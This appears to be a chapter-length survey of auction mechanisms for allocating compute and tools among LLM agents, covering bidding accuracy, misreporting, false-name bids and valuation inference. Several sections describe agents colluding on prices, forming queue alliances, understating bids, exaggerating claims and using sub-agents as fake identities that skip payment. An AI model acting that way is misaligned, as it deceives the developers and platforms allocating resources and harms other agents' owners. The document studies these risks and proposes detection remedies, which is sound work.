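A real clock also has drawbacks. An agent with a value of $34 may have to make nearly 70 decisions at steps of 50 cents. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5-mini never completed the procedure. It stated the right strategy instead of answering step by step, so they recorded no bids from it. The developer also learns only that the winner's value is at least the final price. These experiments sold one item at a time. When prices rise for several resources at once, an agent can sometimes gain by understating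 its demand, as agent 2 could in the earlier example with G and T.

### Explaining the payment rule

A developer who can't use a clock auction may still be able to explain the sealed-bid auction better. Zhu and colleagues added various texts to the prompt for the second-price auction and measured the average distance between bid and value, which was about $3.20 with no added text.

| Text added to the prompt | Average distance |
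|---|---|
| What happens if the agent wins or loses, and the fact that its bid doesn't set its payment | $1.29 |
| The fact that its bid decides whether it wins, not what it pays | $1.95 |
| A request to consider the worst case for each bid | $3.07 |
| A request to consider how the other bidders will behave | $3.93 |
| An instruction to be risk-averse | $4.71 |

The two texts that helped most gave the agent the fact it needed to find the best bid. Their improvements were significant among the four main comparisons, but fell just short of conventional statistical significance after correction for all 20 texts tested. Asking for more reasoning without supplying the fact helped little, and thinking about the other bidders made the agents bid even lower. The risk-averse instruction should have made no difference, because an agent does best in this auction by bidding its true value, whatever its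 attitude to risk.

Similar explanations worked when agents submitted rankings and paid nothing. The same researchers had models act as students ranking four schools, under a procedure in which an honest ranking is always best. When a note explained that a rejection only moves the student on to the next choice, the share of wrongly ordered pairs fell from 4.2 to 0.2 per cent. Asking the models to think one rejection ahead raised the share to 7.8 per cent. A developer who assigns tool seats by ranking could probably give agents a similar note.

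An agent's stated reasons are a poor guide to whether an explanation has worked. Agents bid better when told that the bid doesn't set the payment, yet none of the 600 plans they wrote under that prompt repeated the point. Asking agents to consider the worst case raised the share of plans that mentioned worst cases from 2 to 43 per cent, but bids did not detectably improve. When a plan named an amount, though, the bid was nearly always close to it.

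Zhu and colleagues chose their four main models, from 2024 and early 2025, because those models still made enough errors to study. They also tested GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose bids differed from their values by only 3 cents on average. But rewording the prompt, without changing the second-price rule, made two of these models much less accurate. When the prompt described the highest rival bid as the "price to win", which the winner would then pay, Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose from zero to $8.70, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from $0.12 to $2.24. The two GPT-5 models were unaffected.

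In 145 of its plans, most of them from the reworded version, Claude correctly calculated the best bid for a first-price auction, but the auction was not first-price. With three bidders, the best first-price bid is a third below value. The average value was $24.50, so this mistake would produce an average error of about $8.20, close to what the researchers found. A developer should therefore test each model with the exact wording they plan to use.

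### Where small reasoning models lose value

A wrong bid can come from several steps in an agent's reasoning. Khaleti, Tavakoli and colleagues (2026), in *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?*, separated these steps with a task that a calculator can solve. They told six open models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, what an item was worth and listed five or seven possible bids with the estimated chance of winning at each. The winner would pay its own bid, so the best bid maximises

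chance of winning × (value − bid).

Suppose an item is worth 10 to an agent, and bids of 4, 6 and 8 win with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8. The expected profits are 1.8, 2.4 and 1.6, so the agent should bid 6, although 8 is more likely to win.

The researchers took the winning chances from the closing prices of eBay auctions and from a simulated advertising market. They limited each model's reasoning to a set number of tokens and compared its profit with the calculator's. Without reasoning, each model earned less than the calculator on the eBay data, and the table shows how much of that gap reasoning closed. The last four columns show the percentage of the remaining loss at 768 tokens that came from each cause.

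| Model | Recovered, 768 tokens | Recovered, up to 4,096 tokens | Best bid's profit never worked out | Arithmetic | Cut off before finishing the list | Best bid identified, another chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | 85% | 99% | 2 | 5 | 44 | 48 |
| Phi-4-mini | 42% | 91% | 5 | 2 | 11 | 82 |
| Qwen3-4B | 72% | 100% | 15 | 0 | 63 | 22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66% | 100% | 34 | 4 | 39 | 23 |
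| Qwen3-14B | 72% | 100% | 20 | 3 | 59 | 18 |
| Granite-8B | 65% | not tested | 11 | 22 | 6 | 61 |

Arithmetic errors caused little of the loss except in Granite-8B. The Qwen models mostly ran out of tokens, and they matched the calculator almost exactly when they weren't cut off. A developer who limits tokens to save money can make an agent's bids less accurate. The saving wasn't worthwhile here, because 768 tokens cost less than one cent per decision and the smallest expected profit at stake was $1.75.

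The way the researchers asked for the answer also caused errors. They originally requested it before the model had closed its reasoning block, the part of its output where it works through the problem. Phi-4-mini often gave a different answer from the one in its reasoning. When they closed the block first, the share it recovered rose from 42 to 84 per cent. Developers should check that they have read an agent's answer correctly before concluding that the agent has misreported a value.

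After this correction, DeepSeek-8B and the Qwen models still chose the highest bid on the list too often. It made up 40 to 48 per cent of their wrong answers, compared with about 18 per cent if they had chosen wrong options at random. The researchers had shuffled the options, so the bid's position didn't explain this. Across all six models, wrong answers on the eBay data made profit 7 to 17 per cent lower than the calculator's would have been.

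Choosing the highest bid reduces the profit that the agent was instructed to maximise. But a model that prioritised winning the item over profit might do the same, and the experiment can't rule this out. Such a bias would be natural in an agent rewarded during training only for finishing tasks.

Khaleti and colleagues could detect many errors without knowing the right answer. A simple program read the profits the model had written down and flagged any answer that didn't match the highest one. Replacing the flagged answers with the calculator's bids raised the recovered share to between 84 and 100 per cent. A developer could still use such flags for real compute bids, but would usually have no calculator to supply the replacements.

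### When bidding below value pays

Second-price auctions are a poor place to look for strategic misreporting, because it doesn't pay there. In the Kelly mechanism, it does. Each agent submits a payment, called its bid, and receives a share of the resource equal to its share of all bids. If an agent values the whole resource at *V*, bids *x*, and faces total rival bids of *y*, its profit is

*V* · *x*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*.

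Suppose two agents each value the whole resource at 2. An agent that bids *x* against the other's *y* makes the most profit when a small increase in its bid would raise the value it receives by the same amount, so 2*y*/(*x* + *y*)² = 1. The agents have the same value, so in equilibrium *x* = *y* and each bids 0.5. Each receives half the resource, worth 1, and makes a profit of 0.5.

If both bid 0.1 instead, they still receive half each, but their profits rise to 0.9. If this were the only round, an agent facing a bid of 0.1 would do best to bid about 0.35, which would raise its profit to 1.21 and cut the other's profit to 0.35. Low bids can last only if the agents expect to meet again or don't pursue their own profit in each round.

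*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) tested agents based on Gemini Pro in this game. When the prompt told the agents to maximise profit for the current round only, their bids converged to the equilibrium. In another version with ten rounds, the agents lowered their bids and approached the highest possible joint profit. In one run, an agent cut its bid to 0.1 while its rival bid 0.2. Its profit rose from 0.50 to 0.57, even though it received only a third of the resource. It decided to keep its bid at 0.1 so that the rival would follow.

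The paper concludes that agents tend to cooperate when they play several rounds and know that both can gain. But the prompt in this version explained that lower bids would save everyone money, advised the agent to bid well below the equilibrium, and told it to punish a rival that took advantage. The experiment therefore shows that Gemini can carry out this strategy when given it, but not whether Gemini would come up with it unprompted. The paper shows results from only three such runs.

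Lower bids don't reduce welfare in this example, because the two agents value the resource equally and the payments are only transfers, but they can when values differ. If one agent values the whole resource at 2 and the other at 1, their equilibrium bids are 4/9 and 2/9, so the first agent gets two thirds of the resource. Welfare is then 1.67, compared with 2 if the first agent received everything. If both agents bid 0.1 instead, they split the resource equally despite their different values, and welfare falls to 1.5.

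The timing of an agent's choices can also reveal strategy. In Yao and colleagues' other game, agents chose how much to produce, and higher total output reduced everyone's profit per unit. One agent held back its output for several rounds, then raised it in the last two, when its rival had little or no opportunity to retaliate. A strategic agent would behave this way, but the paper gives this only as an example and doesn't report how often it happened.

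Shah and colleagues also found that agents responded to the rule for ending an auction. In their simulation of eBay, the eventual winner made its last bid in the final scheduled period in 19 of 30 auctions with a fixed end, but in only 2 of 30 when a late bid extended the auction. The agents may have worked out that waiting gave rivals less time to respond. They may also have been imitating the last-minute bidding on eBay that people have written so much about.

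### Misreporting and overreach in shared work

Agents that work together may have reasons to mislead each other even without an auction. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang et al., 2026) studies 15 risks in simulations, including strategic misreporting. In the paper's definition, an agent in a cooperative pipeline has information that the others lack, and it omits, distorts or invents details to improve its own payoff. Later agents then act on the false report, so the work may appear well coordinated. For example, an agent that estimates how much compute each stage needs might overstate its own needs, and the next agent would divide the compute accordingly.

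They list competitive resource overreach as a separate risk, in which agents' individual decisions together overload a shared resource. Overreach doesn't require a false report. If four agents each truthfully request the 30 units they need from a supply of 100, the supply runs short even though each request is reasonable. An audit that looks only for lies would miss it, and a developer who saw only the shortage might wrongly suspect the agents of exaggerating.

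In the simulations, the researchers use a rule fixed in advance to decide whether a risk has occurred, so the result doesn't depend on the agents' own explanations. They repeat each condition and vary features such as incentives while keeping roles and objectives the same. If false reports become more common when the rewards for them are larger, that can be evidence that the agents are misreporting strategically. Huang and colleagues conclude that, for the wider group of risks that includes misreporting, warnings are often insufficient as long as exploiting the other agents remains profitable.

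A similar test could use the three-agent example. The researcher would tell agent 1 that the pair is worth 10 to it and that the other agents' claims total 12. Claiming 13 would then gain it 10 if it paid nothing and lose it 2 under VCG payments. A strategic agent that understood both rules would claim more than 12 only when it paid nothing, while an agent that habitually added 30 per cent would claim 13 in both cases. An agent that overclaimed under VCG because it had miscalculated should stop once the prompt stated its profit from each possible claim. The auctions that Shah, Zhu and their colleagues ran don't include claims without payment, so they don't show how much these models would exaggerate if they paid nothing.

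## Collusion and duplicate identities

Under VCG payments, an agent can't gain by misreporting alone, but two agents can still gain by misreporting together. Suppose agent 1 values the pair of resources at 10, as before, while agents 2 and 3 now value G and T at 4 each. The table shows what happens when agent 1 reports truthfully and the other two misreport.

| Claims of agents 2 and 3 | Who wins | Payments | Gain to agent 2 | Gain to agent 3 | Welfare |
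|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | Agent 1 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 10 and 4 | Agents 2 and 3 | 6 and 0 | −2 | 4 | 8 |
| 10 and 10 | Agents 2 and 3 | 0 and 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

When agents 2 and 3 both claim 10, each pays nothing because its presence seems to take nothing away from the others. Without agent 2, the other agents could get a total value of 10, and with agent 2 present, agent 3 alone claims 10. Each agent's exaggeration lowers the other's payment.

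The agreement needs some trust, since an agent that exaggerates alone loses 2. But neither agent would gain by breaking it. If agent 3 claims 10, agent 2 gains 4 whether it claims 10 or goes back to 4.

Agents can also collude by understating what resources are worth to them. *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) gives an example with two bidders and two goods. One bidder values the goods at 10 and 9, the other at 9 and 10, and each values both together at 18. If both report truthfully, each gets its favourite and pays 8. If each claims to want only its favourite, they get the same goods for nothing. Welfare doesn't change, so a developer who looked only at the allocation would miss the false reports and the lost payments.

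### One agent under two names

A single agent can do what agents 2 and 3 did by using two names. Suppose it values the pair at 8 and either resource alone at nothing. Under one name, it would have to claim more than 10 to win the pair, and would pay 10. If it instead claims 10 for G under one name and 10 for T under another, it gets both free. Welfare again falls from 10 to 8, and this time the agent doesn't have to trust a partner.

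On the internet, a person may need only another e-mail address to create a second identity. It can be even easier for an AI agent, because an agent that splits its task among sub-agents creates new identities as part of its normal work. If the developer's auction treats each sub-agent as a separate bidder, the agent may exploit this without trying to. Suppose one sub-agent compiles a program and another tests it. Each might report that its resource is worth 8, since the whole task fails without it. They win with a total claim of 16 and pay 2 each, although the pair of resources is worth only 8. *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010) describes a deliberate version with the same proportions, in which a bidder who values two items together at $80 beats a rival's $100 bid by using two accounts to bid $80 for each item.

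An agent can gain from a false bidder that never pays. *False-name-proofness with Bid Withdrawal* (Guo and Conitzer, 2012) studies bidders who abandon some of their names after the auction. In the three-agent example, agent 3 could truthfully claim 4 for T and have a sub-agent claim 10 for G. They would beat agent 1, and agent 3 would pay nothing for T. The sub-agent would owe 6, but agent 3 could shut it down before it paid. G would then go unused, and welfare would be 4 instead of 10.

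### Rules that resist false names

A rule is false-name-proof if an agent always does best by reporting truthfully under a single name. Yokoo and colleagues proved that no such rule can always produce the efficient allocation. Their argument works as follows, with numbers added.

Suppose a rival claims 12 for the pair, and two bidders value one resource each at 7. Efficiency requires the two bidders to win. Each would still win after lowering its claim to just above 5, so a truthful rule can't charge either of them more than about 5. Now suppose one bidder values each resource at 7, or 14 for both. It could bid under two names and pay about 10 in total, so a false-name-proof rule can't charge it more than that under one name. But this limit rewards exaggeration, because a bidder that values each resource at 5.5 can claim 7 for each and pay about 10 for a pair worth 11 to it, when it should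 have lost to the rival's 12.

The loss of welfare can be large. Guo and Conitzer cite a result that, under a minor condition, no false-name-proof rule for *m* resources can guarantee more than 2/(*m* + 1) of the best possible welfare. They show that the limit falls to 1/*m* if the rule must also withstand withdrawals. With two resources, the limits are 67 and 50 per cent, and with twenty they are 9.5 and 5 per cent. *Sybil-Proof Diffusion Auction in Social Networks* (2022) reports that no share of the best possible welfare can be guaranteed when bidders recruit each other through a social network. These are worst cases, and a developer's usual losses could be much smaller.

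The simplest safe rule, called Set, sells everything as one bundle to the highest bidder at the second-highest claim. Minimal Bundle improves on it by giving the highest bidder only the resources it needs, then moving on to the next bidder whose bundle is still available. Each winner pays the highest claim for a bundle that overlaps with its own. If one agent used two names to claim G and T, each name would have to pay agent 1's claim of 10. But when agents 2 and 3 are separate and value their resources at 6 each, Minimal Bundle still gives the pair to agent 1, for a welfare of 10 instead of 12. Set and Minimal Bundle also withstand withdrawals. *Robust Combinatorial Auction Protocol Against False-Name Bids* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2000) introduced a third rule, LDS, which achieved higher welfare in simulations than selling one bundle, but Guo and Conitzer show that withdrawals can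 defeat it.

A developer can keep VCG if all reports satisfy gross substitutes, because an agent then never gains by splitting its bid among several identities. Reports for identical processor hours with diminishing returns meet this condition, but those for agent 1 or for a task that needs a minimum number of tokens before it produces anything do not. For identical units, *A robust open ascending-price multi-unit auction protocol against false-name bids* (2005) describes a rising-price auction in which sincere bidding is an equilibrium even when additional units are worth more than earlier ones. In simulations, the auction's welfare was close to the maximum.

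VCG may also be safe when a bidder doesn't know what its rivals want. Suppose two identical processor blocks are for sale, and an agent values the pair at 8. If its rival wants both blocks, bidding under two names can save the agent money. If its rival wants just one, at a value of 4, the agent pays 4 in total under one name but 8 under two. *VCG Under False-name Attacks* (Gafni, Lavi and Tennenholtz, 2019) analyses this choice for bidders whose needs and values are drawn independently from the same distribution. With two bidders, truthful bidding under one name is an equilibrium if each has at least a two-thirds chance of wanting just one item. With three or more, no probability below 1 is high enough to guarantee this for every distribution of values. The result is also of little use against an agent that can see its rivals' tasks and so doesn't have to guess what they want.

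### Alliances in a GPU queue

Language-model agents might not form such alliances even when they could profit from them. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang and colleagues tested whether they do, using a queue for one GPU. Agents A, B and C each had a job with a six-hour stage followed by a four-hour stage. Together they needed 30 hours, but only the first 20 cost $30 an hour, and the rest cost $150 an hour.

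Each agent started with $180, enough for the first stage at the cheap rate, and received $500 for completing it. The second stage would cost $600 at the higher rate, more than the agent then had. An agent that had just finished a stage could use a "guarantee" to move one other agent to the front of the queue, while it went to the back itself. All three agents saw the queue and how many hours remained at the cheap rate.

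The queue began in the order A, B, C. Agent A used the guarantee after its first stage in four of six trials, and never for B. It sometimes said it was creating an ally, and sometimes that helping C would destabilise its competitors without harming itself. But A also explained that B was already next in line, so a guarantee for B would have changed nothing. The choice of C is therefore weak evidence of a plan to exclude B. Agent C's behaviour is somewhat better evidence of an alliance. It moved A forward in four trials and B in the other two, and often described helping A as returning a favour.

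When the guarantee was free, A and C tended to alternate until they had finished both jobs and used all 20 cheap hours, leaving B with nothing. The paper counts this as a failure. But without guarantees, all three agents would have completed their first stages in 18 hours, and none could have afforded to finish. If only finished jobs have value, the alliance produced the best possible result, because 20 hours are enough for just two jobs. It was unfair to B, but it didn't reduce welfare, unlike the collusion in the VCG example.

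An $80 fee for each guarantee weakened the alliance. A and C still helped each other once, but after A finished its job, it had no reason to pay to help C again. Fewer runs met the paper's definition of monopolisation. But B was no better off in this sequence, because only four cheap hours remained when its turn came and its first stage needed six. A fee can therefore break up an alliance without giving the resource to anyone who can use it.

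### Prices without competition

The same paper reports an experiment in which three agents sold identical goods that cost them $10 each. In each of ten rounds, every seller named a price and could send the others a short message, and the seller with the lowest price won the sale. The prompts did not suggest cooperation, unlike those in Yao and colleagues' bidding game. Competition should have pushed prices down towards $10, so the researchers counted a run as collusive if prices rose over the ten rounds or stayed at $15 or more.

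Huang and colleagues ran each of three prompts five times. Collusion appeared in one run with the basic prompt, in none when the prompt also advised sellers to value long-term returns, and in three when it added a patient, long-term persona. They suggest that personas and greater capability may make collusion more likely, but the samples are too small to support this. If the second and third prompts had the same effect, their three collusive runs would all fall under the third by chance one time in twelve. If the true collusion rate were 45 per cent, five runs would still produce no cases about one time in twenty.

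The results show that collusive prices can appear without an instruction to collude. Every seller could send messages, so we can't tell whether the messages were necessary. The definition of collusion is also broad enough to include prices that might drift upwards while each seller experiments on its own.

### Agreement and similar reasoning

Agents can make the same harmful choice without any agreement. Four copies of one model might all request a server because it was idle in the last round, and so overload it. Each copy would have made the same request if the others hadn't existed.

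In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) tested agents that couldn't communicate. In each round, every agent chose whether to ask for one unit of a shared resource. An agent scored a point if it asked when there was enough for everyone who asked, or if it stayed out when there wasn't. Otherwise it lost a point. With four agents and two units, large models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the resource in 72.5 per cent of rounds, and smaller models did so in 53.8 per cent. Agents that decided by tossing a coin would have overloaded it in 31.25 per cent.

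The paper explains the overloads partly by correlation between agents that reason alike. If *N* agents each ask with probability *p*, and every pair has a correlation of *ρ*, the variance of total demand is

*N* · *p*(1 − *p*) · (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*).

With four agents and a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 2.5 times as high as with independent agents, so extreme demand is more common.

But correlation can't be the whole explanation. If agents asked half the time on average, mean demand would be two units. An overload requires at least three requests, so it could occur in at most two thirds of rounds, however strongly the choices were correlated. The actual rate was 72.5 per cent, so the agents must also have asked too often. The measured correlations support this. Groups of three agents that shared a personality prompt made choices close to those of uncorrelated agents, yet a group told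 to be optimistic overloaded a single unit in 89 per cent of rounds, while a group told to be cautious did so in only 25 per cent.

The comparison between large and small models is uncertain too, because personalities and other settings varied along with model size. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of using copies of one model. It does show that a developer shouldn't infer a conspiracy from an overload, since these agents had no way to discuss one.

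The distinction affects what the developer should do, because random delays can separate copies that would otherwise ask at the same moment but don't stop agents that have agreed to exaggerate. VCG payments are the same in both cases. If agents 2 and 3 run on the same model and both sincerely overestimate their resources' value at 10, they also win and pay nothing.

### Remedies and what they assume

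If one developer owns all the agents, it can record which agent created each sub-agent and treat each agent and its sub-agents as one bidder. The compiling and testing sub-agents would then submit a single claim of 8 for the pair and lose to agent 1. This assumes that agents can't obtain identities outside the developer's records.

A platform has to identify owners from outside, and some of the checks that Conitzer and Yokoo discuss work poorly for AI agents. Puzzles that only people can solve would keep out honest agents as well as false ones. A limit on accounts per network address would penalise owners who run many agents behind one proxy, as in the Claude Code incident. A platform could also distrust accounts with few links to established ones, but a new customer's agent may have none.

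Conitzer, in *Limited Verification of Identities to Induce False-Name-Proofness*, proposes checking only some of the bidders. The platform looks for sets of claims that a single bidder would profit from making under different names, and asks the bidders behind at least two names in each set to prove their identities. It removes any name for which it gets no response and runs the auction again. An agent bidding for G and T under separate names could verify only one, so it would lose the other. The method assumes that nobody can prove two identities, and it doesn't stop two real owners from colluding, because both would pass the check.

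Reserve prices, which set a minimum payment for each resource, make collusion less profitable. With a reserve of 3 on G and T, the colluding agents 2 and 3 would each gain 1 instead of 4. A reserve of 4.5 would stop them, but it would also leave both resources unused if agent 1 were absent. To set the reserve well, the developer needs to know roughly what the resources are worth, which the auction was supposed to reveal. Yokoo and colleagues describe a rule that sells one item at a fixed price to a bidder chosen at random from those who claim it is worth more than that price. Groups can't gain from false claims under this rule, but a bidder with several names has more chances to win.

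A charge for each additional name works if it exceeds what the name can earn. In the example, a second name can earn the agent 8, so a charge of 1 would not deter it, while a charge above 8 would heavily burden honest agents that the platform counts as separate bidders. Deposits can discourage agents from abandoning bids, but Guo and Conitzer point out that small deposits may not be enough and large ones may keep honest bidders away. If the platform reruns the auction after a withdrawal, an agent could submit many bids, learn about its rivals from the first result, and keep only the bid that suits it best.

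Limits on messages only hinder coordination that depends on messages. They would make it harder for agents 2 and 3 to arrange their claims of 10, but agent C could still return A's favour in the GPU queue by watching the public record. Hiding bids and winners until the work is finished would remove some of the signals in that record, but it would also rule out auctions with visible prices, which can make truthful bidding easier.

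A developer can use statistical tests to find agents whose claims move together more than their tasks explain. The developer could predict each claim from the task, then check whether two agents' prediction errors are correlated across rounds. Reliably detecting a correlation of 0.3 takes about 85 rounds. With 20 agents there are 190 pairs, so a test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would flag nine or ten pairs even if every agent bid independently. The test is also valid only if honest agents' errors are unrelated, which may not be true of copies of one model. A developer can estimate how similar the copies' errors normally are by giving isolated copies the same tasks and comparing their claims. A correlation test may still miss agents 2 and 3 if both claim 10 in every round, because their claims never vary.

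Another check is to recalculate VCG payments as if two winners were one bidder. Agents 2 and 3 pay nothing for their claims of 10 each, but a single bidder with both claims would pay 10. A gap this large is a reason to verify the agents' identities and claims, but it doesn't prove collusion, because honest agents can also produce a gap. In the original example, where G and T are worth 6 each to agents 2 and 3, they pay a total of 8 as separate bidders and would pay 10 as one.

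## Inferring valuations from choices and bids

When two agents agree to claim 10 for resources worth 4 to each of them, the developer can no longer learn much from their claims about what the resources are worth. Purchases can be better evidence if the agents pay with credits they could have used for something else. An agent that pays 6 credits for a bundle has shown that it preferred the bundle to the credits. Economists call this revealed preference. A developer can still be misled if the agent chose by mistake, out of habit, or to influence later allocations.

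### Choices at several prices

Suppose an agent buys processor hours and tool calls with credits, at prices that change from day to day. Bundle A is four hours and one call, B is one hour and four calls, and C is two of each. The table shows what each bundle cost on three days and which one the agent bought each day.

| Day | Price of an hour | Price of a call | A | B | C | Bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
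| 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 9 | 6 | A |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 6 | 6 | B |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 17 | 8 | 10 | C |

On day 2 the agent bought B although C cost the same, so B must be worth at least as much to it as C. On day 3 it paid 10 credits for C, although the same amount would have bought B and two more tool calls. If the agent always prefers having more, no valuation fits both choices.

The generalised axiom of revealed preference rules out this pattern. A purchase reveals a preference for the chosen bundle over every bundle that cost the same or less that day, and the preference is strict if the other bundle cost less. If a chain of these preferences leads from bundle A to bundle B, the axiom forbids any purchase that reveals a strict preference for B over A. By Afriat's theorem (1967), a finite set of purchases satisfies the axiom exactly when there is a single valuation under which each purchase was the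 best the agent could make with the credits it spent. The developer can therefore check whether any valuation fits the purchases by looking for contradictory chains, without testing valuations one by one.

The theorem also leads to bounds. If purchases *s* and *t* both fit a valuation *u*, then

*u*(*s*) ≤ *u*(*t*) + *λ*ₜ · (cost of *s* on day *t* − cost of *t* on day *t*),

where *λ*ₜ is what one more credit was worth to the agent on day *t*. Quasi-linear utility sets *λ*ₜ to 1 every day, which puts all values in credits. Suppose the agent had bought nothing on day 3. Then B is worth at most 8 to it, and the purchase on day 2 shows that B is worth at least 6. A is worth at least 6, because the agent paid that on day 1. On day 2 it passed over A, which cost 3 more than B, so A is worth at most 3 more than B, or 11. This is a much tighter limit than the 17 that A cost on day 3. The agent never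 bought C, but C can't be worth more than B, so its value is at most 8.

Quasi-linear utility is a stricter condition than the axiom. If the agent had instead bought A for 17 on day 3, its choices would satisfy the axiom, because A cost more than the 6 credits it spent on day 2. But A cost 9 more than B on day 3, so under quasi-linear utility A would have to be worth at least 9 credits more than B, while the day 2 choice implies that it is worth at most 3 more. The choices can be reconciled only if a credit was worth no more than a third as much to the agent on day 3 as on day 2. That could happen if its credits were about to expire, and the developer would then be wrong to treat 17 as the value of A.

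### Willingness to pay from many choices

The axiom makes no allowance for random variation, so one stray answer can make an otherwise consistent agent fail. With many choices, a developer can fit a logit model instead, in which better options are only more likely to win. For options A and B with features *x* and prices *p*,

*P*(A) = *σ*( *c* + *β* · (*x*ₐ − *x*ᵦ) − *λ* · (*p*ₐ − *p*ᵦ) ),

where *σ*(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. The constant *c* captures a tendency to pick whichever option comes first, *β* is the weight of a feature, and *λ* is the weight of one credit. The agent's willingness to pay for the feature is *β*/*λ*. If a tool seat has a weight of 1.5 and a credit a weight of 0.5, the seat is worth 3 credits. Including prices thus supplies the common unit that utilities fitted to choices between events lack.

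*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to hotel rooms. The researchers gave models 240 pairs of rooms that differed in features such as view, floor and price, and told them to choose on behalf of a user. The table compares some of the resulting estimates, in Hong Kong dollars per night, with those from an earlier study of people.

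| Feature | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |
| Access to the hotel club | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Free cancellation | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |

The human figures are only a reference point, since a model need not choose as those guests did. A larger problem is that the estimates depended on how the rooms were presented. Swapping the order of the two rooms raised GPT-4o's figure for the view from 116 to 365 and lowered Llama's from 511 to 193. Cutting the description of the club to a bare mention reduced the estimated value of access by nearly half for all three models. A longer description of the view nearly doubled its estimated value for Gemini and more than quadrupled it for the other two. An agent's owner, or whoever writes a tool's description, could therefore change the inferred value of a resource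 without changing the resource.

Information about the user had even larger effects. After three examples in which the user had picked the more expensive room, the value of club access rose by a factor of 6 to 10. When the prompt described a business traveller whose company paid for everything, the estimate for Gemini reached HK$92,562. The room prices never differed by more than HK$1,600, so this number mostly reflects division by a price weight close to zero. When the user was a student on a tight budget, Gemini always took the cheaper room, so no value could be estimated. Smaller models often picked the first room regardless of its features, or seemed to prefer higher prices. A developer should treat such results as failures of the method, not as valuations.

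The shape of the price term also matters because it determines where on the price scale an agent is sensitive. A straight line assumes that one more credit counts equally at every price, but an agent might ignore prices below 10 and refuse almost everything above it. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of hotel-booking agents, fits three different shapes for this reason.

### Working back from a bid

In an auction where the winner pays its own bid, a single bid can reveal an exact value if the agent bids optimally. Let *H*(*b*) be the probability that the highest rival bid is below *b*, and *h*(*b*) its density. An agent with value *v* that bids *b* expects a profit of *H*(*b*) · (*v* − *b*). Raising the bid slightly wins more often, which gains *h*(*b*) · (*v* − *b*) per credit added, but also costs more whenever the agent would have won anyway, which loses *H*(*b*). At the best bid the two are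 equal, so

*v* = *b* + *H*(*b*)/*h*(*b*).

If the highest rival bid is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, then *H*(4) is 0.4 and *h*(4) is 0.1. A bid of 4 implies a value of 4 + 4 = 8. If the agent faces two independent rivals who each bid uniformly from 0 to 10, the same bid implies a value of 6, because an agent should bid closer to its value when it faces more competition.

Any error in the agent's bidding makes the formula's estimate of its value wrong. If the agent always bids 80 per cent of its value, a bid of 4 means a value of 5, but the formula gives 8. Actual models make such errors. In the three-bidder auctions that Zhu and colleagues ran, GPT-4o bid 82 per cent of its value where two thirds was optimal, so a developer who assumed optimal bids would have overestimated its values by 23 per cent.

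When the agent picks from a short list of bids, its choice narrows its value to a range. In the earlier example, bids of 4, 6 and 8 win with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8. A bid of 6 is best for any value from 8 to 14, and a bid of 8 is best above that. The small models that Khaleti and colleagues tested chose the highest bid too often. If such a model has a value of 10 and wrongly picks 8, the developer will conclude that its value is at least 14.

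### Agents that are still learning

A developer can infer agents' values without assuming that they bid optimally. Haile and Tamer's approach assumes only that agents never bid more than their value and never let a rival win at a price they were willing to beat. If an agent stops at 4, a rival wins at 7, and the smallest allowed raise is 1, the agent's value is between 4 and 8. But such ranges are often very wide, according to *Econometrics for Learning Agents* (Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015).

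Their own method is meant for agents that improve over many auctions. It assumes that, over the whole period, an agent does nearly as well as if it had always made the best single bid. The shortfall is called the agent's regret. The developer needs records of the rivals' bids and the auction rules to work out what other bids would have won and cost.

Suppose an agent bids for a processor block in 100 rounds, and the developer compares its record with two fixed bids.

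| Bids | Blocks won | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| Always 3 | 30 | 90 |
| The agent's own | 50 | 200 |
| Always 5.5 | 80 | 440 |

If the agent had always bid 3, it would have won 20 fewer blocks and saved 110. Assuming it has no regret, a block must be worth at least 5.5 to it. If it had always bid 5.5, it would have won 30 more blocks and paid another 240, so a block is worth at most 8. If the developer allows a total regret of 30, the range widens to between 4 and 9. Comparing the agent's results with those of more fixed bids could narrow the range.

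Now suppose the agent had paid 260 for its 50 blocks because it was still experimenting. The same comparisons imply a value of at least 8.5 and at most 6, which is impossible. The record makes sense only if the regret was at least 30, and at exactly 30 the only possible value is 7. The method thus returns a set of pairs, each consisting of a value and the regret that the agent must have had if that were its value. In general, for every alternative bid *b*′, a pair (*v*, *ε*) has to satisfy

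*v* · Δ*P*(*b*′) ≤ Δ*C*(*b*′) + *ε*,

where Δ*P* is the average change in the chance of winning, Δ*C* is the average change in payment, and *ε* is the regret per round.

Nekipelov and his co-authors applied the method to Microsoft's auctions, in which advertisers bid for clicks. Typical advertisers bid well below their inferred values, commonly by as much as 40 per cent. Regret was tiny for some of each advertiser's listings but spread far from zero for most, which suggests that the advertiser was still learning how to bid on those. The method needs a lot of data. Under the paper's weakest assumptions about how smoothly results vary with bids, halving the error takes roughly eight times as many auctions.

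A developer who needs a single estimate of an agent's value can take the value with the smallest regret, as *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (2016) does. Hartline (2026) reports in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* that a later variant, which treats values with lower regret as more likely, outperformed classical models on data from experiments with people. *Response Prediction for Low-Regret Agents* (2019) extends the approach to agents whose preferences have several parameters, which a developer would need for bundles.

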